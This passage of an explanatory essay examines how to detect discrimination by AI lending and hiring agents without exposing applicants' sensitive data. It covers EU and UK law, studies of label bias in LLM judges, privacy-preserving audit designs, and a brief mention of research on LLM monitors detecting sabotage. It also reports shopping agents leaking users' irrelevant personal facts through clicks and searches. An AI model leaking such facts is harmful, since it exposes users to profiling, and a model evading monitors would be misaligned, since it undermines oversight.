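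That left a gap once a system was in use. A model could pass every test at the provider and still produce a large disparity in one segregated town. The bank has the real applicants and decisions, and it may set the approval cutoff itself. But Article 10(5) didn't cover the bank, so it needed another GDPR exception, such as each applicant's explicit consent. Applicants who consented might not have been typical of the rest.

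### The exception since July 2026

The EU has since widened the exception. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026. It replaced Article 10(5) with a new Article 4a, which also covers deployers of high-risk systems and both providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. According to the preamble, deployers' actions can cause bias too, and bias can arise in systems outside the high-risk category, such as tools that assess applications for public permits or licences.

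The EU AI Act's *Article 4a* imposes the same conditions on everyone who uses the exception:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, must be unable to do the job effectively.
- The organisation must limit reuse of the data, apply state-of-the-art security and replace identifying details with codes or use similar protections.
- Only authorised people may have access, and the organisation must document it.
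- No other party may receive the data or gain access to them.
- The organisation must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- It must record why it needed the data and why nothing else would have worked.

For the newly covered organisations, the possible bias must also be likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to unlawful discrimination.

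The first condition could cause disputes. The bank in the lending town could estimate the gap from a paired test and an anonymous census table, so a data protection authority might reasonably ask why it needed anyone's ethnicity. The bank's best answer is that the estimate would be wrong if the agent used any proxy besides postcode.

The original proposal aimed to let providers and deployers of all AI systems use sensitive data in this way, with appropriate safeguards, according to a summary from the Council of the EU. In January 2026, Europe's data protection authorities recommended that such processing remain strictly necessary and that the law clearly limit its scope, the National Law Review reported. The final version keeps the words "strictly necessary" for everybody. The law firm DLA Piper, in its guide for companies, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), expects the final version to offer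 a clearer way to test for discrimination in recruitment, credit scoring, insurance pricing and medical triage. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, complains in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the package weakens or complicates the safeguards on sensitive data.

Article 4a expressly creates no duty to look for bias for deployers, or for providers of systems outside the high-risk category, so for most organisations the exception is only a permission. Providers of high-risk systems will have such a duty, but the same regulation postponed it to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until then, these provisions do not require a company to check whether its hiring model discriminates, though it may still be liable under discrimination law if someone else finds that it does.

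A second package, usually called the data omnibus, would amend the GDPR but is not yet law. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* describes a proposed exception for sensitive data that end up in AI training sets, and a provision confirming that companies can rely on their "legitimate interests" to develop and operate AI. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that the member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, against the votes of Germany, Austria and Estonia. The European Parliament was due to settle its position in February. These proposals are mainly about training AI. A bank that wants to measure a gap between ethnic groups today has to use Article 4a or an existing exception in the GDPR.

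### Britain's broader permission

British law has long been more permissive about monitoring. The Data Protection Act 2018 allows organisations to process data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation to keep equality of opportunity under review. They may not use the data to make decisions about particular people, and anyone whose data they hold can tell them in writing to stop using it. The permission applies whether a human or an AI system made the decisions being reviewed, so it has never distinguished between providers and deployers.

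Permission doesn't help if someone else holds the relevant data. Britain's equality regulator, the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), faced this kind of problem in its recent work on LinkedIn's tools for targeting job advertisements. The ODI's *Data Ethics Professionals #16*, a notice for a talk by the EHRC's Claire Lesko, explains that employers can choose audiences by attributes such as current employer, education or group membership. These attributes look neutral but can act as proxies, and according to the notice, using them could steer women towards care and administrative work and men towards better-paid technical jobs. The EHRC made recommendations to platforms, and its work with LinkedIn covered transparency, ways to report problems and fairness testing.

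An employer that tells a platform to show an advertisement only to men leaves a record of that instruction. *Targeted online advertising*, REC's guide for recruiters, describes this targeting as likely to be direct discrimination. If the employer targets former pupils of certain schools instead, the record is much weaker evidence. Someone would also need to know the sex of the people who saw the advertisement, and usually only the platform can find that out. People who never saw the advertisement don't know they have anything to complain about.

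Several regulators share responsibility for such cases. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection, gathered evidence from more than 30 employers for its *Recruitment rewired* and has promised to scrutinise automated hiring for discrimination. In September 2026, a parliamentary committee called the law on AI "patchy and confused". The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) recommends a dedicated AI law and a new regulator, and says developers are too free to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems.

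### Misuse and proof

Even someone who supports equality monitoring can want these records restricted, because a list of people's religions or ethnic origins is dangerous in the wrong hands. In the Netherlands, population registers that recorded religion helped the German occupiers find Jews during the Second World War. A more ordinary risk is that a bank that records ethnicity could leak the data, sell it or let it end up in the next version of its lending model. Not keeping such records prevents their misuse without relying on anyone to enforce rules against reuse.

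However, a ban does the most harm to claims of discrimination by proxy. An employer who writes down a prejudice leaves evidence even if it doesn't record anyone's ethnicity, but a bank that uses the lending agent leaves almost none. The bank could truthfully tell a court that it had no data showing any difference between groups A and B, and a refused applicant would have no answer, so knowing less about its customers makes the bank safer from such claims.

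The second problem seems more common in job and credit decisions. Britain permits monitoring but forbids basing decisions about individuals on the data, which seems better than a general prohibition. The argument for this approach is weaker for attributes such as sexual orientation, which many people conceal for good reason and which an employer may have no other way of learning.

Article 4a is a compromise that mostly helps organisations willing to investigate themselves. Its rule against access by other parties protects applicants from misuse of their data, but it also keeps the data from claimants and researchers. It is unclear whether an auditor hired by the bank would count as another party. Equality bodies can request documentation about AI systems through the authorities that supervise the market, but that documentation may not include individual applicants' ethnicity.

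Courts can slightly reduce the advantage of secrecy. In *Meister* (2012), a rejected job applicant in Germany asked whom the employer had hired instead. The EU's Court of Justice found no right to that information, but held that a national court could consider an employer's refusal to disclose anything when deciding whether there was a case to answer. This puts some pressure on an employer that has records, but much less on one that never collected them or has already deleted them as Article 4a requires. A bank could find the 24-point gap, correct it and delete the data on time, and the group B applicants it had already refused might never learn why.

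## Keeping the attribute from the monitor while a separate auditor uses it

Hiding group membership from a monitor can protect applicants' privacy and keep the monitor's prejudices out of its verdict. Both aims allow someone other than the monitor to have the information. A bank could give the group column to a separate auditor, who would tell the monitor only the approval rate for each group. In the lending town, those two rates would distinguish the 0-point, 24-point and 40-point worlds, which all produced the same log.

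The privacy argument holds even if the monitor is perfectly fair. In *Navigating Demographic Measurement for Fairness and Equity*, a Center for Democracy & Technology guide, Bogen (2024) warns that careless collection of demographic data can increase surveillance of marginalised communities and lead to misuse as serious as human rights abuses. The impartiality argument depends on how judges behave when they know someone's group, and the evidence on that is mixed.

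### Judges who can see the group

Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, tested whether language models mark the same text differently when its filename suggests a different author. Popov asked three recent models to score the writing in four documents from 0 to 10. Some copies had filenames ending in "from Sergey" and others in "from Chen". Each model scored every version 152 times. The table shows how many points the Chen label added or removed compared with the Sergey label:

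| Document | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching assignment | +0.07 | −0.21 | −0.11 |
| Book extract | −0.08 | +0.07 | −0.35 |
| Article on junior chess | −0.01 | −0.28 | +0.01 |
| Exam answer | +0.03 | +0.22 | +0.24 |
| Average | 0.00 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

The averages are tiny because larger effects on individual documents cancel out. When Gemini scored the same version repeatedly, 95% of its scores fell within about half a point of their average, so a shift of 0.35 could easily push a borderline document below a cutoff. These results are better evidence that an irrelevant label can change a verdict unpredictably than that there is a general prejudice against Asian authors. The evidence for prejudice is weak because Popov used only one name of each kind and the effect often changed direction.

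Other studies also disagree. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, found that four older models agreed less with statements when told that the author was from China. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, found that labels giving an author's gender or ethnicity barely affected six older models' choices, though labels about age and education did affect them. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) found that authors' prestige did not affect the scores two models gave manuscripts or the errors they found. None of these models had to decide whether another system had discriminated. Still, a monitor that assesses whether a refusal was reasonable has to form some opinion of the applicant, and a label could affect it.

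Hiding the group can also lead a sympathetic evaluator to judge its members more harshly. *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon, 2015) studied companies that hired through France's public employment service. J-PAL, a research centre that promotes randomised trials, describes the design in *Discrimination in Hiring and Anonymous CVs in France (CV Anonymes)*. The service invited firms with more than 50 employees, and 62% agreed. For each vacancy, an employment agent chose suitable applicants, and a random draw decided whether the firm received ordinary résumés or ones without names, addresses, photographs, ages, nationalities and family details.

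The firms interviewed minority candidates 2.4 percentage points less often than other candidates when résumés were ordinary, and 13 points less often when they were anonymous. The gap in hiring also widened, by 3.7 points.

This was probably because the volunteers were unusually sympathetic employers. They had been more likely than firms that did not volunteer to interview minority candidates, and they seem to have made allowances for interrupted careers, which were more common among those candidates. Anonymous résumés still showed the interruptions but removed the signs of minority status that may have led employers to excuse them. J-PAL's *Unintended effects of anonymous resumes* warns that a compulsory scheme might have a different effect because it would include less sympathetic firms. The French government abandoned the policy in 2015.

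These employers were making decisions, not monitoring them, but a monitor might need the same context. If a hiring agent rejects a refugee because of a two-year career gap, a monitor without information about the person's background may classify the rejection as reasonable.

However, *How does information access affect LLM monitors' ability to detect sabotage?* reported in 2026 that AI monitors often detected sabotage better when they had less information. Deleting the group column also may not hide the attribute from an AI monitor, since language models can often infer gender and nationality from redacted chat logs.

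### Shopping through an anonymous agent

In *Private Again*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) argue that an AI shopping agent could hide both a buyer's sensitive attributes and the proxies for them. The agent would use its own account, pay with a single-use card and send the goods to a parcel locker. Without the buyer's name, home address or purchase history, the shop couldn't guess the buyer's race or set prices by it, even indirectly.

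The same disguise would remove the proof of discrimination. A US customer who alleges disparate treatment usually has to point to a similar customer from another group whom the shop treated better. A claim of disparate impact requires data on outcomes for each group. If every customer is an anonymous agent, the shop has no records that could establish either claim. American courts also dismiss a lawsuit at the start unless the complaint states specific facts that make discrimination plausible, and an anonymous customer would struggle to find any.

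If the disguise worked perfectly, this loss of proof would matter less, because the shop would have little opportunity to discriminate against the agents' users. The danger is that an imperfect disguise could destroy the evidence of discrimination without preventing it. Mukherjee and Chang concede in a footnote that payment data, a delivery address, links between sessions or the technical details of a device might reveal who the buyer is. The purchase itself is another clue, because an agent must tell the shop what it wants to buy, and the shop could charge more for products that mostly one group uses.

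*SPILLage* (Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) tested how much unnecessary information shopping agents reveal. In its 180 tasks for Amazon and eBay, the user's messages mixed facts the agent needed with facts it didn't. In one example, a user who wants affordable glucose test strips also mentions a divorce. The agent has to reveal an interest in diabetes products, but it could also disclose the divorce by typing it into the search box or by browsing a section for single mothers.

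The researchers ran two agent programs on three OpenAI models, for 1,080 runs. Every combination revealed irrelevant facts, mostly through clicks and other actions. On Amazon, one program running on GPT-4o explicitly disclosed such facts 905 times through its actions and 182 times through typed text. In a small test with 13 invented users, telling the agent not to use irrelevant information raised the rate from 59 to 86 disclosures per 100 actions.

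These counts probably overstate what a shop would learn about protected attributes. The irrelevant facts included harmless ones, such as a preference for Bluetooth, and the AI model that counted the disclosures had a list of the facts to look for. The agents also ran on models that are now old, and three commercial products varied widely in a small check.

An observer who can't see the pages a research agent visits may still learn a good deal about its user. In *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025) used only the internet addresses that agents visited and the times of the visits. Over several sessions, they recovered up to 19 of 32 user traits with high accuracy. An internet provider could do this, but a single shop would lack the necessary data.

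The assumption that no proxies leak is therefore false for the agents in these tests. The most promising remedy is to remove irrelevant facts before the agent starts. When Roh and colleagues did this, task success rose by as much as 17.9 percentage points and hardly fell in any setting.

Total anonymity is also much less practical for loans and jobs than for shopping. A lender needs to know something about the person who will repay, and an employer eventually has to meet the person it hires. Even among shoppers, Mukherjee and Chang expect wealthy and technically skilled people to get good agents first, leaving everyone else more exposed. They suggest that agent providers could keep records of whom they represent and release them only on a judge's order. The seller would not know who the buyer was, but the records would still be available as evidence.

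### Calculating with a column that nobody holds

The simplest way to separate the monitor from the group data is to give the data to another team in the same organisation, an option in Bogen's guide. This is cheap, but the organisation still holds the full set of group data, which a thief or a curious manager could obtain.

Secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate a result from their combined data without showing each other their data. One method is secret sharing, which splits each number into random-looking parts.

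Suppose six people apply for loans. Each applicant's phone records their group as 0 for group A or 1 for group B. It picks a random whole number from 0 to 99 and sends it to the auditor. It then subtracts the random number from the group number, adds 100 if the result is negative, and sends the answer to the bank.

| Applicant | Group (secret) | Auditor's share | Bank's share | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
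| 1 | A (0) | 63 | 37 | Approve |
| 2 | A (0) | 19 | 81 | Approve |
| 3 | A (0) | 95 | 5 | Refuse |
| 4 | B (1) | 39 | 62 | Approve |
| 5 | B (1) | 87 | 14 | Refuse |
| 6 | B (1) | 11 | 90 | Refuse |

Adding an applicant's two shares and keeping the last two digits gives the group number, but neither share reveals anything alone. For example, the bank's share for applicant 4 is 62. The auditor's share must be 39 if the applicant is in group B and 38 if in group A, and the phone was equally likely to pick either number.

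The bank and the auditor can now calculate the approval rates:

1. The bank tells the auditor that it approved applicants 1, 2 and 4.
2. Each party adds up its shares for all six applicants and keeps the last two digits. The auditor gets 14 and the bank gets 89.
3. They exchange these totals. The sum is 103, which ends in 03, so three applicants belong to group B.
4. They repeat the calculation for the three approved applicants. The auditor gets 21 and the bank gets 80. The sum is 101, so one approved applicant belongs to group B.

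The approval rates are therefore one in three for group B and two in three for group A, and the monitor receives only these rates.

In this version the auditor sees the bank's decisions. The phones and the bank could instead split both the groups and the decisions into shares. To count approvals in group B, the parties would then have to multiply two hidden numbers, *x* and *y*. One method uses extra random numbers *a* and *b* and their product *c*, all of which the parties hold only as shares. They reveal *x* − *a* and *y* − *b*, which look random, and use

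*xy* = (*x* − *a*)(*y* − *b*) + (*x* − *a*)*b* + (*y* − *b*)*a* + *c*.

Every hidden number on the right appears by itself or is multiplied by a known number, so each party can compute its share of the answer without the others. According to *Co-designing for Compliance* (He, Baranowska and colleagues, 2026), the Boston Women's Workforce Council uses multi-party computation to compare pay by gender and race while keeping each participant's data confidential.

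The method hides the data, but its results can still reveal someone's group. If the bank had approved all three members of group A and nobody from group B, it could have worked out everyone's group from the two approval rates. Repeating an exact calculation can also reveal a person's group. If a seventh person applies and the number in group B rises from three to four, the bank knows the newcomer is in group B. If the bank and the auditor secretly combine their shares, they can rebuild the whole column.

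### A hiring protocol and its trial

He and colleagues developed a complete protocol for monitoring AI hiring systems with InfoJobs, a Spanish job platform. A trusted third party, such as a research centre or charity, collects the sensitive data, partly because European law doubts that applicants can freely consent when an employer asks. The protocol works as follows:

1. The platform sends each candidate to the third party's website with a code that replaces their name. The candidate can give their ethnicity, religion or other details, or decline.
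2. The third party converts the answer into a number and uses −1 for anyone who declines. The employer receives a share for every candidate, so it can't tell who answered.
3. The third party adds a random number to the answer and sends the sum to the employer. It keeps the negative of the random number as its own share and deletes the original answer.
4. The employer supplies its rankings and decisions. The two parties test each hidden number for membership of a group and leave out the dummy values, without reconstructing anyone's answer where either can see it.
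5. Only results for whole groups come out. They cover who applies, how prominently the system ranks them, whom the employer selects, and how often it selects qualified candidates.

Unlike the auditor in the loan example, the third party briefly sees every answer, so candidates must trust it to delete them.

The paper is inconsistent about when to ask candidates for consent. According to its legal analysis, the third party should ask only after candidates know the result, so that they don't feel pressure to agree. In its technical description, candidates go to the third party right after they apply. Asking later seems better for free consent, but candidates' results could then affect whether they answer.

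He and colleagues call for a minimum number of candidates before anyone relies on a result, but they don't set one. They suggest reporting a margin of error, which for a selection rate *p* among *n* people is roughly

1.96 × √[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*].

At a selection rate of 48%, the 95% margin of error is plus or minus 4.4 percentage points for a group of 500 people and about 20 points for a group of 25. A minimum group size would also protect privacy, since the exact selection rate for a group of one reveals that person's result.

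InfoJobs tried the system on 1,778,532 applications from 687,638 candidates for 8,429 job offers, dating from January to June 2024. The calculations took about 46 minutes. A data scientist built the system in about five months, with help from colleagues. In a separate check on invented data, the results differed from those of an ordinary calculation by about a billionth.

The trial is good evidence that the calculations are practical on a large platform, but it didn't test whether people would trust the arrangement. InfoJobs simulated the third party itself, so one company held both sets of shares. The trial used only age and gender, which candidates could already give the platform voluntarily, so it doesn't show how many would answer questions about their ethnicity or religion.

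Small groups could be a serious obstacle. The job offers in the trial attracted an average of about 211 applications. If 5% of applicants belonged to one ethnic minority and half of them answered the questions, the result for a typical job would depend on about five people. Combining jobs would produce larger groups but could hide gaps, as it did in the pymetrics data.

The protocol also assumes that both parties follow the rules and don't collude. That is easier to believe of a charity appointed by a regulator than of a contractor chosen and paid by the employer. The protocol doesn't specify when a gap should cause alarm, either. Difficulty choosing legally suitable thresholds limited InfoJobs' immediate use of the system for automatic alerts.

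### Adding noise to the answers

With differential privacy, the auditor would usually hold the real data and publish only results with random noise added. A parameter, ε, controls the strength of the protection. For any two datasets that differ by one person, and any set *R* of possible results,

Pr(result in *R* | one dataset) ≤ e^ε × Pr(result in *R* | the other).

If ε is 0.5, adding or removing someone's record can make a result at most about 1.65 times as likely, so anyone who sees the result learns little about that person.

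Suppose the auditor publishes the number of people in a group whom the bank approved. One person can change that number by at most 1. A standard method adds noise from a Laplace distribution (a symmetrical curve with a sharp peak at zero) with a scale of 1/ε. Here the scale is 2, so the chance that the noise exceeds *t* approvals in either direction is e^(−*t*/2), and the noise is within 6 approvals about 95% of the time.

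Six approvals hardly matter in a large group but can swamp the result for a small one. The table assumes that the group's size is public and its approval rate is 48%. It compares the noise with the ordinary margin of error, which also affects exact methods such as multi-party computation:

| People in the group | Error from added noise | Ordinary margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | ±1.2 points | ±4.4 points |
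| 100 | ±6 points | ±10 points |
| 20 | ±30 points | ±22 points |

With 20 people, the noise alone could hide the lending agent's 24-point gap. A larger ε would reduce the noise but weaken the privacy guarantee.

Repeated reports make the problem worse because their privacy losses add up. Ten reports with ε at 0.5 can have a combined ε of 5, which would allow one person's record to make a set of results up to about 148 times as likely. The auditor could keep the total at 0.5 by dividing it equally among the reports, but each report would then need ten times as much noise. With daily updates, like those on InfoJobs' dashboard, a monitor would soon have either very noisy results or weak privacy.

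He and colleagues chose multi-party computation partly because samples in hiring are often small. The bank and auditor could also combine the two methods by adding the noise inside their joint calculation, so that neither holds the full column or sees an exact result. The bank could then no longer be sure of the seventh applicant's group, but the error for small groups would return.

### Who declines to answer

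A voluntary survey can supply the group data for any of these designs without guessing anyone's race from their name or address. But the people who answer may differ from those who don't.

Suppose the auditor surveys all 1,000 applicants in the lending town after the bank has decided on their applications. In group A, 80% of both approved and refused applicants answer. In group B, 80% of approved applicants answer but only 40% of refused applicants do, perhaps because they no longer trust anyone connected with the bank.

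| | Approved and answered | Refused and answered | Apparent approval rate | True approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 288 | 112 | 72% | 72% |
| Group B | 192 | 104 | 65% | 48% |

The gap appears to be 7 points instead of 24. Encrypting the answers would protect the respondents, but the calculated gap would still be wrong.

The auditor knows that the bank refused 400 people and that only 216 of them replied, so it could try to correct for the missing answers by giving those replies more weight. This would raise the estimated gap only to 8 points. The correction assumes that the refused applicants who didn't reply have the same mix of groups as those who did, but 156 of the 184 who didn't reply belong to group B. If refused applicants in both groups had been equally likely to reply, the same correction would have recovered the full 24 points.

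A low response rate isn't always misleading. If only half of group B answered, but approved and refused applicants were equally likely to answer, the apparent approval rate would still be 48% on average, with a wider margin of error. The auditor usually can't tell from the replies whether this is the case. He and colleagues suggest reporting a range of possible gaps when whether people answer may depend on the attribute itself, though they warn that the range may be too wide to support a decision. They leave the question of who declines and why to future studies.

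Asking applicants for the attribute before the decision would prevent the result from influencing who answers. But they might worry that their answers, or a refusal to answer, could count against them.

### What a blinded monitor can ask

Besides the overall gap, the monitor could ask a separate auditor for each group's approval rate within each postcode. In the 40-point world, these rates would show that the agent also favours group A among applicants from the same postcode, without revealing any individual's group.

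It could use the same method to study written reasoning. A monitor might read redacted hiring files and mark each one where the agent treated a career gap as a serious problem. The auditor would then count the marks for candidates with a gap in each group. If the agent had objected to the gap for 60% of those in group B and 30% of those in group A, the counts would reveal a pattern that can't be seen in any single file. This could expose unstated bias like that in Claude's verdicts on Tamika Williams and Todd Baker.

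Each further question, however, divides the applicants into smaller groups and may reveal more about individuals. Someone has to limit what the monitor can ask. The choice of design affects both the answers it gets and the risks that remain:

| Design | What the monitor can learn | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Separate team in the same organisation | Exact gaps, overall and within postcodes | The organisation can still misuse or leak the column |
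| Multi-party computation | The same gaps, without any party holding the column | The parties collude or enter false data, or results expose people in small groups |
| Differential privacy | Approximate gaps for large groups | Noise hides gaps affecting small groups, and repeated reports weaken privacy |
| Voluntary survey | Gaps among the people who answered | People who decline differ from those who answer |

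None of these designs is enough by itself to establish why a gap exists, so the monitor still needs a paired test, access to the model, or evidence about who repays loans and does well in jobs. The monitor also needs the bank's cooperation, because a bank can hide the gap by entering false decisions, or stop taking part if it dislikes the first result.
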